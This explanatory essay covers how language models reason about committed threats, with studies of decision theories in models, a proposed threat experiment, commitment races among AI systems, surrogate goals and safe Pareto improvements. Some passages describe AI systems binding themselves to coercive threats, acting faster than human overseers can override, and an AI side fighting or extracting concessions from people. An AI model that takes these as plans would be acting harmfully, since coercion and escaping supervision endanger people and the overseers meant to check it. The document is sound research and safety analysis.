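EDT and FDT now recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Grok 4 got about the same figures and still chose one box, which none of the three rules recommends. It may have learned that one-boxing is the answer to Newcomb's problem without learning why.

### How training can change the answer

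A model's stated view can also change as a side effect of training. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the experimenters trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn high grades. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

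For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. Each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15, and training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07, while each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though each answer would earn 1 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

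After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 2024 question set, 24 of Kimi's 130 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The experimenters chose an artificial set-up to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training.

Even then, Kimi's opinion depended on the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, it said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, it said no every time, before and after training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Such answers are quite stable, but the question is philosophical, and a model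 that gives them might still give in to a threat in the middle of a task.

### An experiment to isolate the disposition

A better test would present a model with a threat that really is committed and vary only whether the rival bound itself before or after it could inspect the model. The stakes could match those in the running example and come from a budget the model needs to finish a task. The rival would be a short program the model can read, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, so the model could check that nobody can stop the punishment.

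In one group, the rival first reads a forecast of how the model would reply, which is right 90% of the time, and binds itself to the threat only if the forecast is that the model will pay. In the other group, the rival binds itself first and reads the forecast afterwards, when it can no longer make any difference. The model knows the order of events, receives the threat in the same words in both groups, and then either transfers 20 or refuses. The theories predict:

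| Disposition | Rival inspects, then commits | Rival commits, then inspects |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yields | Yields |
| EDT | Yields | Yields |
| FDT | Refuses | Yields |
| Blanket refusal | Refuses | Refuses |

An FDT agent refuses only in the first group, where the threat depends on how the agent would reply and 90% accuracy is enough to make refusing worthwhile. The forecast should come from a separate program that has analyzed the model's earlier replies, because a copy of the model might refuse if the prompt looked like a test.

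A model that yields in both groups might follow either CDT or EDT. To tell them apart, the experimenter could offer some models in the first group a device that forces them to refuse any threat. The offer would come after the inspection but before the models learn whether a threat is coming. A causal reasoner would then decline the device, and an evidential reasoner would accept it.

The experiment would need many more samples than the ten that Kundu and colleagues took for each decision, because ten samples leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. With 200 replies in each group, the standard error of the difference would be at most 5 points. A model that usually refuses would receive a threat in only about a tenth of its encounters in the first group, so collecting 200 replies from it could take 2,000 encounters. The experimenter should also vary the story and avoid the well-known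 blackmail cases, so that the model can't recall an answer from the literature.

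## How badly would yielding serve a powerful AI among rivals?

Suppose such an experiment showed that a capable AI system yields to committed threats. Yielding would do little harm if the system's rivals could seldom commit to threats. It would matter most in a multipolar setting, where there are several powerful actors and none can dictate to the rest.

### Why threats could matter more among AI systems

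People seldom make ruinous threats and carry them out even less often. Daniel Kokotajlo, who described commitment races, gives several reasons why AI systems may differ. An AI system could bind itself permanently by altering its own code, whereas a person can't simply choose to be bound to lifelong revenge. Rivals might also find the AI system's commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people. Reputation may also protect targets less, because one threat could outweigh all later ones or because the target expects to meet few other powerful agents.

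The last point matters most for a causal reasoner, because its main reason to refuse a committed threat is concern for its reputation. Kokotajlo adds that people do make brutal threats, especially where nobody keeps order.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, an AI system could commit to erasing private information, which a person can't reliably do, so others could trust it with more of it. But ransomware would also work better if attackers could guarantee that they would restore the files after payment. In the running example, a target that expects punishment with probability x even after paying will pay at most 100(1 − x). If x is 50%, the attacker can extract 50, but with a guarantee it can extract almost 100.

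### How could an AI system commit itself?

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, surveys the methods AI systems might use to make commitments. A good method would cover many kinds of commitment, work for systems built in different ways, and use fewer resources than the resulting agreements were worth. None of the methods clearly does all three.

Large-scale training produces opaque AI systems, unlike those that early writers on AI safety often imagined, which were simple enough that they could read each other's code. Two systems trained separately may understand each other less well than two people do, because people share an evolutionary history. AI systems might later rebuild themselves to be readable, but a rival would still have to make sure that a system had not already arranged for something in the outside world to undo its commitment.

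Another possibility is an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power that inspects the parties and vouches for their intentions. It's unclear how much more power it would need, since scientists still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the systems it inspected improved.

An easier approach works only where a chain of trust already links the parties. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can verify their agreements through B.

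Leskelä concludes that these methods suit cooperation better than threats, because they require some effort from the other side. A target can decline to help verify a threat against itself. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The people who set up an arbitrator could also forbid it to verify threats.

A causal reasoner might still check whether a threat is committed. Suppose the target thinks there is a 15% chance that it is. If the target refuses without checking, it loses 15 on average. If it checks first, it loses 20 only when the threat is committed, an average of 3. It would therefore give up as much as 12 to check. Checking can't change whether the threatener has already bound itself, so a causal reasoner ignores that threateners bind themselves because targets check.

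Leskelä also makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are better suited to destruction than to complicated trade. The Soviet Union apparently built one during the Cold War to ensure nuclear retaliation with little human involvement, although it told outsiders little about the device. Such devices are easy to understand but work badly in unexpected conditions. Unusual weather has contributed to false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches. The obstacles to readable code and arbitrators therefore do little to rule out crude threats, which need only a device that the target can see and understand.

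### Who loses when an AI system yields or refuses?

In the running example, yielding moves 20 from the target to the threatener, while carrying out the threat destroys 110. Clifton compares carrying out a threat to going to war, since both waste resources the parties could have kept.

Suppose a punishment also costs bystanders 50, perhaps by damaging a network they share with the target. If 10% of rivals are unconditional committers and the rest are responsive and predict perfectly, the average results per rival are:

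| | AI system always yields | AI system always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner | −20 | −10 |
| The rival | +20 | −1 |
| Bystanders | 0 | −5 |
| Everyone together | 0 | −16 |

The owner prefers a policy of refusing threats, while the rival and the bystanders prefer a policy of yielding. Once a committed threat has arrived, the owner also prefers yielding.

The comparison changes if making threats takes substantial resources. Suppose every rival that makes a threat first spends 15 on the means to commit. All rivals threaten a yielder, so the total loss is 15 per rival. Only the unconditional committers threaten a refuser, and the total loss is 17.5 per rival, which makes the two policies almost equally wasteful. Bystanders also have more reason to favour refusal if they could be the next targets, because a successful threat gives the rival more resources to threaten them with.

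A threatener that knows it faces a causal reasoner can demand 99 instead of 20. The owner then loses 99 per rival if the system yields, but still only 10 if it refuses. For the owner, yielding to such a demand is almost as bad as suffering the punishment, although the resources still exist and someone else has them.

### What if the AI system guards human interests?

Rivals gain by threatening what a target values, so an AI system that cares about people gives them a reason to threaten people. Suppose the system manages 1,000 units of resources for a community, and a hostile rival commits to doing 900 units of harm unless the system meets its demand. If the system follows CDT, it will give up anything worth less than 900 to protect the community, which may be left with little more than 100.

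Refusing could be even worse. Kokotajlo imagines people creating an AI with good values that gets into so many fights that they wish they had built one with a pointless goal instead. Great suffering can be far worse than losing resources. If the demand is 200 and the harm would be 10,000, a policy of refusing is better only if fewer than 2% of rivals are unconditional committers. Designers are unlikely to know that share accurately enough to stake people's safety on it.

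Yielding may also fail to bring lasting safety. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* models conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities, where both sides would rather divide the resources than fight. Suppose they contest 100 units, each side has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 40 units from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40.

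If the AI side will have an 80% chance of winning next year, people will then expect only 10 from war, and the AI side could demand almost 90. Unless the AI side can commit to the earlier terms, people do better by fighting now. A guardian that follows CDT would see this too, so it yields when yielding settles the matter but may fight when a concession would only lead to larger demands. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and measuring them better, so that neither side misjudges its chances.

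### Reasons to doubt the danger

Trained AI systems may not be causal reasoners. Clifton warns in a research agenda that some could follow complex rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. The Effective Altruism Foundation's edition of the agenda adds that systems trained among other agents might acquire something like the human habit of refusing unfair offers. Kokotajlo later argued that people and machines do not start as pure consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, and that they may have learned defences against exploitation. The models in Payne's crisis games rarely yielded, though their rivals had made no binding commitments. But if developers ask experts for a theory of rational choice, the experts may well recommend CDT.

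Rivals may also be unable to tell how a system reasons, but this protects a yielder only while they believe that yielding is rare.

Many AI systems will also operate under laws and human supervision. Clifton notes that the law doesn't usually let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Supervisors can stop a system from carrying out its own threats or from giving in to someone else's, but they may prefer to yield too, and they can't always intervene in time. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it and trusted it. Laws also have little effect where no court can enforce them, and if one power could enforce them on everyone, the world would no longer be multipolar.

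### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra aim that an owner gives an AI agent so that rivals will threaten something harmless instead of something the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In the running example, it works as follows:

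1. Before any threat, the owner makes the agent treat a rival's burning 9 units of its own money as being as bad as a loss of 100.
2. The owner lets rivals verify this.
3. A rival can now threaten to burn the money or to do the real harm, which would cost it 10. The agent is equally likely to yield to either threat, so the rival chooses the cheaper one.
4. If the agent yields, the owner loses 20, as before. If it refuses, the rival burns its money and the owner loses nothing.

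The benefit depends on how often the agent yields:

| Chance that the agent yields | Owner's average loss from a real threat | Owner's average loss from a surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 28 | 18 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 |

An agent that always yields gains nothing from a surrogate goal, because the goal reduces the damage only from threats that fail. A causal reasoner still benefits from a surrogate goal if it sometimes fails to notice a threat or wrongly thinks the threatener is bluffing.

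The owner would like the agent to refuse every surrogate threat, since refusing does the owner no harm. But rivals would notice and go back to threatening real harm, so the agent has to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models do this. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys an advertisement. In the second version of that scenario, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

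Simply instructing the models worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked much better. The first prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version. The model answers the last prompt without seeing the surrogate threat, so it can't reason that burning money is harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

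The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some at first tended never to yield, so the experimenters changed the instructions to get more varied answers. Models also sometimes gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The results therefore show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but they are weak evidence of how often it would yield by default. They also do not show how a rival could verify the surrogate goal.

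The Effective Altruism Foundation's edition of Clifton's agenda raises another problem. An agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, and so on. Each new goal has to lower the threatener's cost slightly. If each lowers it by 10%, ten of them lower it from 10 to about 3.5. A threat is then profitable if the agent yields more than 15% of the time, down from 33%, so rivals have reason to make more threats.

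### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those were, and leaves someone better off in at least one case. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* and illustrated it with two countries that both want to annex an oil-rich desert. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) requires a transformation f of the parties' programs p such that their payoffs U satisfy U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p, with a strict gain for someone under at least one p.

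For example, two countries could simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, the first would win it 60% of the time, and each would lose 20 by going to war. Fighting is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while awarding the territory by a random draw with the same odds is worth 60 and 40. Whoever loses the draw would still expect to gain by fighting, so a causal reasoner honours the result only if it has bound itself to do so.

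Making conflict less destructive can backfire if it encourages people to take more risks. In the game of Chicken used earlier, suppose a safety device reduces each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 2. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each now goes straight 50% of the time instead of 10%. They crash in 25% of games instead of 1%, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5.

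Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, prevent this by preserving the players' incentives. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never do this by default, because swerving always pays it more. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes without a crash produce only 6. The players therefore agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting, and then to do the following:

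| What they write | Original payoffs | What they do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

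Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In the random equilibrium, each still dares one time in six, but the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. Neither player needs to know how the other would have played.

If the players have no option to concede, they can involve an outside investor. They agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead of crashing and pay the investor 12 each, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. An investor who expects this in one game out of 36 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the right to those payments. The players share that sum.

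Agreements like these may be easier to enforce than surrogate goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that outsiders can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, so courts or reputation can enforce them. To verify a surrogate goal, a rival needs to understand how the agent makes decisions.

Parties may still decline an improvement that would benefit them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three obstacles: agreeing may encourage higher demands, refusing may signal toughness, and each side may prefer a different improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses a partial solution to the first: an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. This removes the penalty for taking part, but an agent that expects a safer conflict might still demand 60% from everyone instead of 50%.

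Early decisions can also rule out these agreements. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use them by default, but fears that people or early AI systems may make commitments that prevent them from doing so. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

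### Rules against threats and policies of refusal

Governments could also punish threateners directly. To deter threats in the running example, the expected penalty must exceed the 20 that a threat against a sure yielder earns. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests giving each AI agent a unique identifier, so that others can learn how it has behaved. But an agent that could escape retaliation could also use its identifier to build a reputation for carrying out threats. Neither measure deters a rival that is beyond the reach of the law and has no need of future partners.

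Designers can also build in a policy of refusal before rivals inspect the system. Kokotajlo suggests adding a component that recognises exploitation and blocks any action that would reward it. A clever rival would search for demands the component misses, and a component that is too sensitive would reject useful bargains. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, unlike a surrogate goal, a commitment never to give in harms the other side.

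They also describe a way to combine the two, where the agent yields less often to real threats than to surrogate ones. Suppose it yields to 30% of real threats and 90% of surrogate threats. A rival then expects to lose 1 from a real threat and gain about 17 from a surrogate one, so it chooses the harmless kind. The owner still loses 18 on average. If a rival ignores the surrogate goal, out of incompetence or because it doesn't believe in it, the agent will refuse 70% of that rival's real threats, and the owner will lose 100 each time.
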